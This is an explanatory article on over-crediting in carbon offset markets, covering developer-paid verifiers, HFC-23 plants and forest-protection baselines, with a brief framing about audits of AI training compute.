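# Over-crediting in carbon offset markets, verifiers paid by their clients, and the lesson for audits of AI compute

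## How a carbon credit is issued and who pays the verifier

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a company called the project developer claims to have kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The developer might run a wind farm, protect a forest or hand out efficient cookstoves. It sells its credits to firms and governments, which count them against their own emissions. Buyers cannot observe emissions that never happened, so the market relies on verifiers, accredited auditing firms that must check and approve a developer's claim before the project earns credits.

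Verifiers have approved many claims that were far too high. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits those projects received represented real reductions (*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*). Over-crediting means issuing more credits than the tonnes a project actually avoided or removed.

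Accredited verifiers may have approved such numbers because the project developer usually chooses and pays them, an arrangement known as client-pays. The same concern now arises in AI policy. Some laws already impose extra duties when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold, so somebody has to check the figures that AI developers report. If developers choose and pay those auditors, compute audits could go wrong the way carbon audits did. Whether they would depends on what went wrong with the carbon audits, and client-pays is only one possible cause.

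### The sum behind a credit

The number of credits comes from a short subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

A hypothetical dairy farm has 2,500 cows. Their manure rots in an open lagoon and gives off methane equivalent to 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per cow per year, or 10,000 tonnes in all. The farm installs a digester, a sealed tank that traps the methane so the farm can burn it for electricity. Escaped methane and power for the pumps still account for 1,500 tonnes of emissions. The digester also takes in straw that a nearby greenhouse used to burn for heat, so the greenhouse now burns natural gas, which adds 500 tonnes. The farm can claim 10,000 − 1,500 − 500 = 8,000 credits for the year.

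The 10,000 tonnes are the baseline, the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The greenhouse's 500 tonnes are leakage. Verra, a US non-profit and the largest issuer of credits in the voluntary market, defines leakage in its *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) as net changes in emissions that occur outside the project's boundary but are attributable to the project. An inspector could in principle measure the 1,500 tonnes, and perhaps the 500, but not the baseline, because the open lagoon is gone once the digester is running.

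The baseline also depends on additionality, which means that the activity would not have happened without revenue from credits. If the farm would have built the digester anyway because the electricity alone pays for it, the true baseline is the 2,000 tonnes that the farm and the greenhouse emit today. None of the 8,000 credits then represents a reduction in emissions, even if the farm reads its meters carefully.

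The farm must calculate its credits using a methodology, the approved rulebook for its type of project. The methodology covers where to draw the boundary, how to set the baseline and demonstrate additionality, which equations to use and what to monitor. The registry is the body that approves methodologies and projects and issues the credits. People in the trade often use "registry" only for the database of credits and call the body a standard or a crediting programme, but Verra both runs the database and issues the credits.

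### From project design to retirement

This section uses Verra's main programme, the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), as its example. The steps below follow Verra's *VCS Project Lifecycle*, and the prices come from its *Program Fee Schedule* (2026), in force since July 2026.

| Step | Who acts | Main document | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Project developer picks a methodology and a verifier | Project description | Project developer pays Verra $1,500 |
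| Validation | Verifier checks the design | Validation report | Project developer pays verifier |
| Registration | Verra reviews the file | Project review report, if Verra has queries | Project developer pays Verra $3,750 |
| Monitoring | Project developer records data | Monitoring report | Project developer bears its own costs |
| Verification | Verifier checks the claimed tonnes | Verification report | Project developer pays verifier |
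| Review and issuance | Verra reviews, then issues credits | Credits with serial numbers | Project developer pays Verra $5,000 for the review, half of it an advance on the levy of $0.23 per claimed tonne |
| Sale | Project developer, brokers, buyers | Transfer record | Buyer pays seller; whoever starts the transfer pays Verra $0.02 per credit |
| Retirement | Final holder | Public retirement record | Holder pays Verra $0.02 per credit |

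The farm's project description contains the baseline, the case for additionality and the monitoring plan. Before Verra lists the project as "under validation", the farm must show that it has engaged a verifier. Under Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025), a letter of intent is sufficient proof, and Verra keeps that proof private. The public then has 30 days to comment on the project.

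Validation checks the project plan before there are any results. The verifier compares the project description with the rules and, if satisfied, signs a validation report. Verra also reviews the file, but mainly to check that the verifier assessed the project against the rules properly and explained how. Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025) states that these reviews "do not replace validation or verification". Verra sends any queries to the verifier, which has 90 days to answer. After three rounds without a satisfactory reply, Verra can send the request back.

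Then the digester runs. The farm logs its data and writes a monitoring report stating the tonnes it claims. A verifier checks that report and signs a verification report, and Verra reviews the result in the same way as before. Once Verra approves, the farm can ask for its credits, and Verra gives each one a serial number and deposits it in the farm's account. The monitoring and verification then repeat, with no more than five years between requests. (Projects whose carbon could escape again, forests above all, must also put part of their credits into a common reserve, from which Verra cancels credits if, say, a fire releases the carbon.)

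The credit can then be traded as a commodity, and it may pass through several brokers before its last holder retires it. Retirement permanently removes the credit from circulation and lets that holder count the tonne against its own emissions.

If Verra finds that it issued too many credits because of a project developer's fraud, negligence or honest mistake, the developer must replace the excess by cancelling credits it still holds or buying others. Verra can demand this for six years after issuance, or until twelve months after it accepts the project's next verification report, whichever is later. A verifier that did poor work risks a warning, a report to its accreditation body or suspension.

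### Where the money goes

By the time it receives its first credits, the farm has paid Verra roughly $12,000 for its account and the reviews. The advance already covers the $1,840 levy on 8,000 tonnes. The year's credits would sell for about $49,000 at $6.10 each, the average price in 2025.

The farm must also pay the verifier, at a price the two agree between themselves. Verra's schedule doesn't set one. In most crediting programmes, project developers hire and pay verifiers directly, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), produced by an expert group convened by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), a standard-setting body. Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, said on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast episode *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*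 that project developers select and pay all the auditors at all the major registries.

The verifier's income therefore comes from the party that gains most from a high credit count. The verifier also pays the registry. Staying on Verra's approved list costs it between $5,000 and $9,000 a year, depending on how many of Verra's programmes it works in. The buyer depends on the verifier's judgement but has no contract with it.

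International auditing standards and many programmes forbid contingent fees, so a verifier can't agree to be paid only if its verdict is favourable. But it can still hope to be hired again, which Giles thinks is enough to bias the verdict. The scarcity of verifiers doesn't quite fit her picture of auditors competing for clients. ICVCM counted about 80 across 14 programmes in 2025 and described a persistent shortage of qualified staff. A firm with more work than it can handle should find it easier to turn down a bad client, though less so if one client brings a large share of its business.

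Registries also earn more when projects are bigger, but they differ in how much income they lose by cutting a claim. Verra charges its levy on the tonnes a project developer claims. In Verra's own example, a project claims 100,000 tonnes and owes $23,000. If the review then cuts the claim to 50,000 credits, the levy is still $23,000, or 46 cents a credit instead of 23. Verra therefore loses little beyond the two-cent fees on later transfers and retirements. Gold Standard, another large voluntary registry, charges by the credit issued, so it loses income when it cuts a claim. Its *Fee Schedule* (2025) lists a fee of 25 cents a credit, or 15 cents plus 2% of the credits themselves.

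### The UN market and the voluntary market

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments set up under the Kyoto Protocol, issued credits through the United Nations for projects in developing countries. Instead of cutting their own emissions, states could use these credits to meet their Kyoto targets, and firms could use them to meet legal obligations under emissions trading schemes. The CDM called its verifiers "designated operational entities", and there too the project developer chose the firm and signed the contract with it.

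Buyers in the voluntary market have no such duty. They want to meet a climate pledge or advertise a product as carbon neutral, and they mostly buy credits issued by independent bodies such as Verra and Gold Standard. Probst and colleagues count 3.3 billion credits issued by the CDM and a smaller Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, or 63% of the total, and 1.9 billion issued by the independent bodies. Their count leaves out national schemes, which are small. The Kyoto schemes issued most of the credits from chemical plants and heavy industry, while the independent bodies issued most of those from forests and household stoves.

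Voluntary and compliance carbon markets have become harder to separate. Airlines can use some independently issued credits to meet their obligations under CORSIA, the UN aviation body's offsetting scheme. *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, by Sylvera, a firm that rates carbon credits, linked nearly a quarter of that year's retirements to compliance schemes and projected that compliance demand would overtake voluntary demand by 2027.

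The carbon credit market is small. Sylvera counted 168 million credits retired in 2025, 4.5% fewer than the year before, and estimated that final users spent $1.04 billion, up from $980 million. The host of the Kleinman Center podcast gave a lower estimate of about $500 million for 2024, down from a peak of about $2 billion in 2021. Such totals depend heavily on which transactions are included. Retirements fell again in the first quarter of 2026 while average prices rose slightly, according to Carbon Pulse's *Carbon credit volumes fell in Q1 while higher-rated units drove market value* (2026).

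### Four ways to claim too much

A claim can be too high because the project produces more of whatever earns the credits. Suppose the credits pay so well that the farm keeps 500 extra cows for their manure. The calculated baseline rises to 12,000 tonnes, project emissions and leakage rise proportionally to 2,400, and the farm collects 9,600 credits. Without the project, there would have been 2,500 cows and 10,000 tonnes of emissions, so the real reduction is 7,600 tonnes, and the claim is too high even though every meter reading in the monitoring report is accurate.

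The baseline may also be too high from the start. For example, a new water law might have forced the farm to cover most of the lagoon anyway, so that emissions without the project would have been 4,000 tonnes. The real reduction is then 2,000 tonnes, but the farm still receives 8,000 credits. The error is in the farm's estimate of what would have happened without the project, which may have looked reasonable to everyone when the farm wrote it.

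The choice of parameters can also inflate the number of credits. The farm converts cows to tonnes by multiplying by 4, a figure the methodology may let project developers choose from a range of published values. If the best evidence supports 3, the baseline should have been 7,500 tonnes and, with the other terms unchanged, 2,500 of the 8,000 credits don't represent real reductions. Researchers can check a parameter like this by measuring it on some farms, which they can't do with a baseline story.

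Finally, the data can be false. The farm might report 2,500 cows when it owns 1,800, or make up readings for months when the meter was broken. This is the only form of over-crediting described here that requires anyone to lie, since a project developer can do all the others while following the methodology exactly. Probst and colleagues trace much of the over-crediting they found to that kind of latitude: favourable data, unrealistic assumptions, and methods that were unsuitable or outdated when the registries approved them or became so later.

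## HFC-23 plants that made more waste gas in order to be paid for destroying it

Nineteen refrigerant factories, most of them in China, provide some of the best evidence that project developers produced more of whatever earned the credits. The factories made HCFC-22, a refrigerant for air conditioners and a raw material for PTFE, the non-stick plastic. Making it also produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas that factories in developing countries usually vented. The CDM counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that installed an incinerator could claim 11,700 credits for every tonne it burned.

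Burning the gas cost very little. Schneider and Graichen (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, estimated the cost at $0.30 to $0.80 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, including the incinerator. Both worked at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. They assumed that HCFC-22 cost $1.70 per kilogram to make and that every 100 kilograms of it came with 4 kilograms of waste gas, the CDM's default ratio at the time. The table gives their three scenarios, and its last column repeats the calculation for the 3% ratio that the CDM adopted later.

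| Price of a credit | Cost of destruction per tonne of CO2 equivalent | Net credit income per kg of HCFC-22, 4% ratio | Same, 3% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.80 | $1.03 | $0.77 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $2.11 | $1.58 |
| $10 | $0.30 | $4.54 | $3.40 |

At $5 a credit and a 4% ratio, the credits bring in more than the product costs to make. Schneider and Graichen calculated that above roughly $4 a credit, it would be profitable to build a factory just to burn its waste gas, even if nobody bought the refrigerant. Prices then rose far above the range they had considered and peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. One Indian producer earned 66% of its fluorochemical revenue from HFC-23 credits in the 2009 financial year, according to a campaign group in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *UN CDM Acts to Halt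 Flow of Millions of Suspect HFC-23 Carbon*. China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65%, according to Munnings, Leard and Bento's *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016). Even after that tax, a plant in the $10 scenario with a 3% ratio would keep about $1.12 per kilogram of HCFC-22, two-thirds of what it cost to make.

### The two caps in AM0001

The CDM's methodology for these projects is called AM0001. Early on, the Öko-Institut had warned of the danger, and the CDM's Methodologies Panel, the experts who advise its Executive Board on such rulebooks, had discussed whether credits might tempt plants to change how they produced. From its third version, AM0001 therefore excluded new factories by requiring at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004. It also capped the two quantities that a plant manager could push up.

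One cap applies to the waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 that a plant makes per tonne of HCFC-22. AM0001 credits the ratio only up to 3% or the plant's lowest annual ratio in 2000–2004, whichever is lower. The other cap applies to output. A plant can earn credits only on as much HCFC-22 as it made in its best year of that same period. Leaving out some small deductions, the sum is:

credits = 11,700 × creditable HCFC-22 × creditable waste ratio

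A plant with a 3% cap might make 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, all of it creditable. At a ratio of 3%, it produces 30 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 351,000 credits for burning them. At 4%, it has 40 tonnes to burn but earns the same number of credits. At 1.1%, it has only 11 tonnes to burn and earns 128,700 credits.

The cap removes the reward for making more waste gas than before, but a plant still loses money by making less. The manager who brings the ratio down from 3% to 1.1% gives up 222,300 credits. At $10 each, they are worth $2.2 million, more than the $1.7 million it costs to make the 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. Without credits, a plant has a reason to make less HFC-23, because the gas is wasted raw material. Schneider and Graichen noted that the chemical company DuPont had brought the ratio at its Louisville plant down to 1.37% and found that this paid for itself.

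Suppose that without credits the plant would have run at 1.1% and vented 11 tonnes of HFC-23. With credits, it makes 30 tonnes and burns them all. But 19 of those tonnes exist only because of the credits, so 222,300 of the 351,000 credits represent no reduction in emissions.

### What the monitoring reports showed

The UN publishes project developers' monitoring reports online, so anyone could check how the plants had operated. The campaign group CDM Watch, later renamed Carbon Market Watch, did so in 2010 and asked the UN to change the methodology. The group's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* is based on a review of the project documents of all 19 registered plants and 163 monitoring reports for which the CDM had issued credits.

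Between 2000 and 2004, before the credits began, the waste ratio ranged from 1.64% at one Chinese plant to 5.44% at another, and at many plants it varied considerably from year to year. Once the credits began, the ratios varied less. At eleven plants the ratio was at the cap or slightly above it in report after report. Carbon Market Watch thought it very unlikely that this would happen at so many plants by chance, though it didn't calculate a probability. At three other plants the ratio moved above and below the cap. At one more it was below the cap in the first report and above it in every later one, and the group wondered whether the managers had worked out the rule in the meantime.

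Several plants made almost exactly the maximum quantity of HCFC-22 eligible for credits each year, or a few per cent more. One Chinese plant (project 767) made some 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached this cap, then cut back, and in April 2008 it shut down altogether. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. In its *Note on AM0001* (2010), the CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap, six that exceeded it and two that produced less than it allowed.

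The most informative reports cover periods in which a plant had already used up its creditable output for the year, so its waste ratio no longer affected how many credits it received. Carbon Market Watch found only two such reports, one from the Quimobásicos plant in Mexico and one from Changshu Haike in China (project 1105). In both, the ratio fell well below the cap. At Changshu Haike it averaged 1.1% over the five months from December 2008 to April 2009.

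*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), published in the journal *Climate Policy*, also found that plants produced less HFC-23 when they earned nothing for destroying it, and that the CDM's rules seemed to determine their total HCFC-22 output. Its data also came from the registered projects, so publication in a journal adds credibility to the analysis, but the article isn't independent evidence.

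Verifiers had approved all 163 of those reports before the credits were issued. The UN climate secretariat's web page *Project for HFC23 Decomposition at Zhejiang Dongyang Chemical Co., Ltd., China* lists the monitoring report and the verification report together. This plant was one of the eleven whose ratio stayed at or just above the cap. A verifier who checked a single report from it would have seen a ratio that met the cap and, presumably, a correct multiplication. AM0001 limited how much waste gas could earn credits but not how much a plant could make, so the verifier had no breach to report. Seeing the pattern required comparing several years of reports from one plant, or reports from a dozen plants.

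### Other explanations for the pattern

Two uncredited periods are weak evidence for a claim about nineteen plants. The Methodologies Panel noted that the waste ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the type and age of its catalyst. Load doesn't explain what happened at Changshu Haike, because the panel found that output in those five months was in the plant's typical range. A fresh catalyst might explain it, but then two plants on different continents would both have had to install one just as their credits ran out. The simpler explanation is that both plants could make less waste gas, and did so when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it.

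It's less clear how far this applies to the other plants. Changshu Haike had the lowest historical ratio, and under AM0001 its best year, 1.64%, would have been its cap. The fall to 1.1% cut its waste gas by about a third, much less than in the example with the 3% cap. Some of the other plants were "swing plants", built to switch between HCFC-22 and older refrigerants, and engineers find it harder to lower the ratio in those. Nobody knows whether such a plant could have got close to 1.1%.

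The panel also suggested that the ratios might cluster because AM0001 didn't stop project developers from measuring the HFC-23 in their waste streams several times and reporting whichever value they preferred. If some plants did that, part of the clustering came from the choice of readings, and those plants made less waste gas than they reported. They would still have been over-credited, but a surprise inspection with a second instrument could have caught the false reports. The same inspection at a plant that really had a 3% ratio would only have confirmed its claim.

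The stoppages also have a fairly innocent explanation. Every plant needs maintenance, and a manager who earns credits for only part of the year will naturally schedule it for the other part. A plant that did only this would make no more HCFC-22 over the year than it otherwise would have. The panel was also unsure how to interpret the historical period, in which 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the final year. Managers may have raised output to win a higher cap, or they may have been meeting fast-growing demand.

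In November 2010 the panel summarized its findings in the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues*. It found the allegations correct for the plants in question but not for every plant. It couldn't identify which plants had inflated their baselines or rule out that some had, and it recommended a revision. It declined to judge the project developers' conduct.

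Even where credits led a plant to make extra HCFC-22, the effect on the climate depends on which other plants made less as a result. Plants in industrialised countries mostly burned their HFC-23 already, so if the extra output displaced theirs, the credits for it represented almost no reduction. Newer plants in developing countries, which AM0001 excluded, often vented the gas, so displacing their output prevented emissions. The amount prevented depends on those plants' waste ratio. Montzka and colleagues had estimated 3.7% from measurements of HFC-23 in the atmosphere. The campaigners disputed this in a follow-up note, Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186*, and showed that a rival set of measurements would give 2.86%.

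Even at that lower figure, most of the credits would match real cuts in emissions. A plant that makes an extra 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a waste ratio of 3% earns 351,000 credits. If another plant with a 2.86% ratio makes 1,000 tonnes less and so vents less gas, emissions fall by about 335,000 tonnes. Carbon Market Watch thought even 2.86% was probably too high, since newer plants should be cleaner. But on these numbers, deliberately raising the waste ratio does more damage than making extra HCFC-22, unless the extra production displaces plants that already burn their waste gas or makes the refrigerant so cheap that people buy more of it.

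### An estimate in which the errors cancel out

Munnings and colleagues argue that the critics counted only over-crediting, when a fixed baseline can also be too low. If a plant would have grown without the CDM, its emissions would eventually have risen above the cap, and any gas it burned beyond the cap is a reduction that earned no credit. They call this under-crediting and set out to measure both errors for 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, which accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 that the CDM covered.

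For each plant they compared the baseline that the CDM had assigned with a projection of what the plant would have emitted without credits. The projections start from the plant's emissions in 2002, before its owners knew of the scheme. The low one assumes that plants would have installed incinerators anyway over the decade to 2015, the high one that none would have and that emissions would have kept growing. The middle one has emissions rising by 4.6% a year until 2007 and then staying flat. These are the results for the case that Munnings and colleagues think closest to the CDM as it really operated:

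| Projection without the CDM | Over-credited, tonnes of HFC-23 | Under-credited, tonnes of HFC-23 | Net effect on emissions, million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +118 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | about 0 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −503 |

In the middle row the two errors differ by just 15 tonnes of HFC-23, and Munnings and colleagues conclude that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions. When they also varied the strength of the perverse incentives, their results ranged from an increase of 147 million tonnes to a decrease of 555 million.

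The range is so wide that the conclusion depends on which projection is chosen. The growth rate in the middle row came from correspondence with a single expert, Archie McCulloch, who thought that a plant might raise its emissions by up to 25% over five years. That projection doesn't allow for a plant voluntarily lowering its waste ratio, as Changshu Haike and Quimobásicos did when their credits ran out. Munnings and colleagues also assume that the plants burned all their HFC-23, including the part that earned no credits. Some did, according to the Methodologies Panel, but Carbon Market Watch had found monitoring data suggesting that others destroyed only the creditable part and vented the rest. If so, some of the uncredited reductions never happened. Munnings and colleagues acknowledge that the public data don't allow a proper statistical test.

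Their argument does show that HFC-23 credits had some value. The incinerators destroyed a great deal of gas that would otherwise have reached the atmosphere, and Probst and colleagues later estimated that 68% of these credits were real, far above their average for all projects. But even in the middle row, about one credit in seven represented no reduction, and a buyer who held one of those did not benefit from another plant destroying gas without payment.

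### Suspension, a lower cap and the bans

The Executive Board had a lot at stake, because by mid-2010 HFC-23 projects had received 52% of all credits the CDM had ever issued. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, publicly defended the methodology, AM0001, to the annoyance of the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010). The Board nevertheless asked plants for ten years of production and sales data, and it put AM0001 on hold at its November 2010 meeting. At the same meeting, according to the UNFCCC's *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights* (2010), it released credits to 12 HFC-23 projects whose claims it had been reviewing. On 29 November the Zhejiang Dongyang plant received 1,093,122 credits for gas it had burned in two months of 2009.

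The economist Raphael Calel thinks a body like the Board will always end up paying. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, describes a game in which the project developer decides whether to produce, and then the Board decides whether to issue credits. The Board would rather the plant had never made the extra gas. But once the plant is running, the developer will vent the gas if the Board refuses, since burning it costs money and brings in nothing. The Board therefore issues the credits, and the developer, expecting this, produces. Calel argues that better measurement wouldn't help, because the Board would do this even if it knew the true baseline exactly. He thought the problem could be solved if the Board found a way to commit itself to refusing, or if a public fund paid for the incinerators directly.

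He was only partly right. The Board did tighten the rules, adopting a revised AM0001 in November 2011, according to the UNFCCC's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The new version credits a waste ratio of 1%. No plant in the data had run below 1.1%, so managers could no longer gain by keeping the ratio high. The CDM also no longer needed to know what each plant would have done without credits, because it paid for less gas than any of them was likely to make.

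CDM Watch's *Note on the Proposed Methodology Revision for AM0001* (2011) had asked for a cap of 0.2%, because at 1% the credits could still be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself if credit prices were high. By the Öko-Institut's cost figures, that happens at about $15 a credit. The new cap applied only when a project renewed its crediting period, which lasted seven or ten years, so most plants stayed under the old cap at first. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) criticized this delay. It also reported that China was threatening to vent all its HFC-23 if Europe stopped buying the credits, which is the central threat in Calel's game.

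The EU barred companies in its emissions trading scheme from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand did the same from December 2012. Munnings and colleagues consider such bans largely unfounded if they rest only on the claim that the projects were paid for far larger emission cuts than they made.

### The Russian plants that dropped the caps

Better evidence of what the plants were doing came from Joint Implementation projects in Russia. Two factories, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, each made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. The Kyoto rules counted a tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These factories too earned credits for burning their waste gas. Two of the three projects at first used AM0001 with its caps. In June 2011 their developers switched to monitoring plans without the caps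 and applied the change retroactively from January 2010.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that from the second quarter of 2011, waste HFC-23 and SF6 at both of these projects jumped to levels the plants had never recorded. The third project, which covered SF6 at Perm, never had caps, and waste generation rose there as soon as the project started. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of product, and little from higher production. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without caps.

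These data resolve some of the doubts about the CDM plants, where the evidence came from two short gaps in crediting. Here the rules changed on a known date, and all four production lines made more waste gas as soon as doing so earned more credits. An ageing catalyst can't explain that. The comparison also suggests that the caps in AM0001, though flawed, had kept the CDM plants from making much more waste gas. But it doesn't show what the managers intended. "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," Anja Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the charge.

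The verifiers' reports on the Russian plants are harder to excuse than those on the CDM plants. The original project documents stated that the factories had burned some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, and accounted for legal limits on emissions. The revised plans of 2011 stated that the factories had burned none before and that no such limits applied. One verifier, Det Norske Veritas, confirmed the first version, and another, Bureau Veritas, confirmed the second. Bureau Veritas also approved monitoring reports in which plants burned more HFC-23 than they had generated and leaks of the gas were negative.

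## Forest-protection credits and the choice of baseline

To earn extra credits, the developer of a forest-protection project needs only a forecast of deforestation that turns out too high, whereas an HFC-23 plant had to make extra gas. Such projects, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), supply nearly a quarter of the voluntary market's credits, according to *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West, 2025).

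An invented project protects 100,000 hectares of tropical forest, where clearing one hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project developer predicted that 2,000 hectares would disappear this year without the project. Satellite images show a loss of 300. Leaving out leakage and the reserve for fires, the sum is:

credits = (predicted loss − observed loss) × tonnes per hectare = (2,000 − 300) × 400 = 680,000

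An unprotected forest elsewhere in the country, with similar slopes, roads and past losses, loses 500 hectares in the same year. If the project's forest would have lost the same area without protection, the project saved 200 hectares, or 80,000 tonnes. The other 600,000 credits represent no reduction. The project still cut deforestation by 40%.

A 10% error in the predicted loss, which no verifier can measure, would change this claim by 80,000 credits, compared with 12,000 for a 10% error in the observed loss.

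### Where the older methodologies left room

Under Verra's older methodologies, the project developer picked a reference region, measured how fast it had lost forest over some historical period, and used a model to turn that history into a forecast. The invented project could have reached its 2,000 hectares like this:

| Basis of the forecast | Predicted loss, hectares a year | Credits |
|---|---|---|
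| Remote reference region, ten-year average | 500 | 80,000 |
| Region closer to a road, ten-year average | 1,000 | 280,000 |
| Same region, latest five years only | 1,400 | 440,000 |
| Same region and years, with the rising trend extended | 2,000 | 680,000 |

A developer could defend each of these steps. The road might soon reach the project, recent years are often a better guide than earlier ones, and some trends continue.

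The developer could also choose which methodology to follow. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared the four methodologies that 44 early projects had used. The "drivers" in the table are conditions that affect clearing, such as how easily people can reach the forest.

| Methodology | How similar the reference region had to be | Ways to predict future loss | Projects |
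|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Exposure to drivers within ±10% of the project's range | Regression or historical average | 11 |
| VM0007 | Within ±20% | Regression, historical average or population growth | 15 |
| VM0009 | No defined requirement | Logistic regression on past loss | 3 |
| VM0015 | Within ±10% | Regression, historical average or simulation | 15 |

Verra had at least one early warning about this latitude. SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023) reports that Kyle Holland, who audited the draft of VM0015 for Verra, wrote that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and proposed an amendment. Verra's final version let project developers choose between his amendment and the text he had warned about. Lucio Pedroni, who had put VM0015 forward, told SourceMaterial that some users had abused Verra's system and that a few projects had overestimated their impact as a result.

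Even the observed loss depended partly on which areas a developer chose to include. In the Madre de Dios region of Peru, the company Bosques Amazónicos planned to leave out of its project the areas where Brazil-nut harvesters had cut down trees. Verra told the company that this was unacceptable. A few days later the company and its auditor met and decided to take no further action, according to an auditor's report that SourceMaterial saw. Verra didn't change the number of credits and later called its warning a "miscommunication".

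But a baseline can be far too high even if nobody deliberately chose a favorable one. Brazil lost forest quickly until 2004, and then new government policies sharply reduced the losses until 2012. Projects that had based their forecasts on the earlier years received credit for a decline that the government had caused, because baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) lists poor foresight, fixed baselines and deliberate inflation as possible reasons for high forecasts. A high forecast alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused it.

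### The January 2023 investigation

On 18 January 2023 the Guardian, Die Zeit and SourceMaterial, an investigative journalism outlet, reported that about 94% of the credits from a group of Verra's forest projects had no benefit for the climate. They used data from two studies by Thales West, a former project auditor, and his colleagues. One covered Brazil and the other, then a preprint, covered six other countries. For each of 29 projects, the journalists compared the number of credits that the researchers' estimate of avoided deforestation would justify with the number the project had received over the same period, according to Verra's database. In total, the projects had received about 95 million credits, while the estimates justified 5.5 million.

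The results varied widely between projects. The journalists found no benefit at 21 of them. Seven deserved between 52% and 98% fewer credits than they received, and one had done 80% better than it claimed, according to a summary in Verra's *Response to questions regarding The Guardian and Die Zeit REDD+ criticism*. The 94% is a share of credits, not of projects, so a few large projects can change it substantially. It covers less than a tenth of the billion credits that Verra had issued by then, and only some of its forest projects, but the Guardian's headline applied the finding to Verra's rainforest offsets in general.

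The journalists also used a third study, from the University of Cambridge, to check 32 projects, 19 of which were among the 29. They calculated that the projects had exaggerated the deforestation they avoided by 406% on average, and that only six had not exaggerated it.

Verra called the findings baseless, and its chief executive, David Antonioli, left soon afterwards. The voluntary market lost more than $1.1 billion in value that year, and Swinfield and colleagues think the controversy contributed to the fall.

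### Two ways to find a comparison forest

West and colleagues estimated how much forest each project area would have lost without the project by constructing a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas. They searched a pool of candidate areas in the same country for a mixture, say 60% of one area and 40% of another, that resembled the project's forest and had lost trees at the same rate in the years before the project. They then kept the mixture fixed and compared its losses with the project's after the project started. The method assumes that, without the project, the project's forest would have continued to lose trees at the same rate as the mixture.

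West and colleagues' first study appeared in 2020 and covered 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, using rural properties as candidate comparison areas. They found less deforestation than in the synthetic control at only a third of the projects, according to Verra's technical review. Their 2023 preprint started with 27 projects, spread over 31 sites, in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. The candidate areas were randomly placed circles the size of the project. They dropped five sites because the comparison fitted poorly, and found some evidence of avoided deforestation at six of the other 26. The effect was significant at half of the Peruvian sites and none of the African ones.

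They could find the baselines for 18 projects in public documents. These projects were expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls as baselines, 5.5 million of those credits (6.2%) would have represented real reductions. (The journalists also got 5.5 million, but for a different set of projects and for credits Verra had issued.) The work later passed peer review and appeared in *Science*, as The Conversation's *Worthless forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* reported.

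The Cambridge study, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2022), used much smaller units. It divided the forests of 40 projects in nine countries into pixels of 30 by 30 metres and paired each with an unprotected pixel in the same country that had a similar slope, elevation, and distance to the nearest town and the forest's edge. Over the first five years, the projects' pixels lost 47% less forest than the matched pixels (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%). Pixel matching assumes that no unmeasured feature of a place affects both its risk of clearing and its chance of becoming a project.

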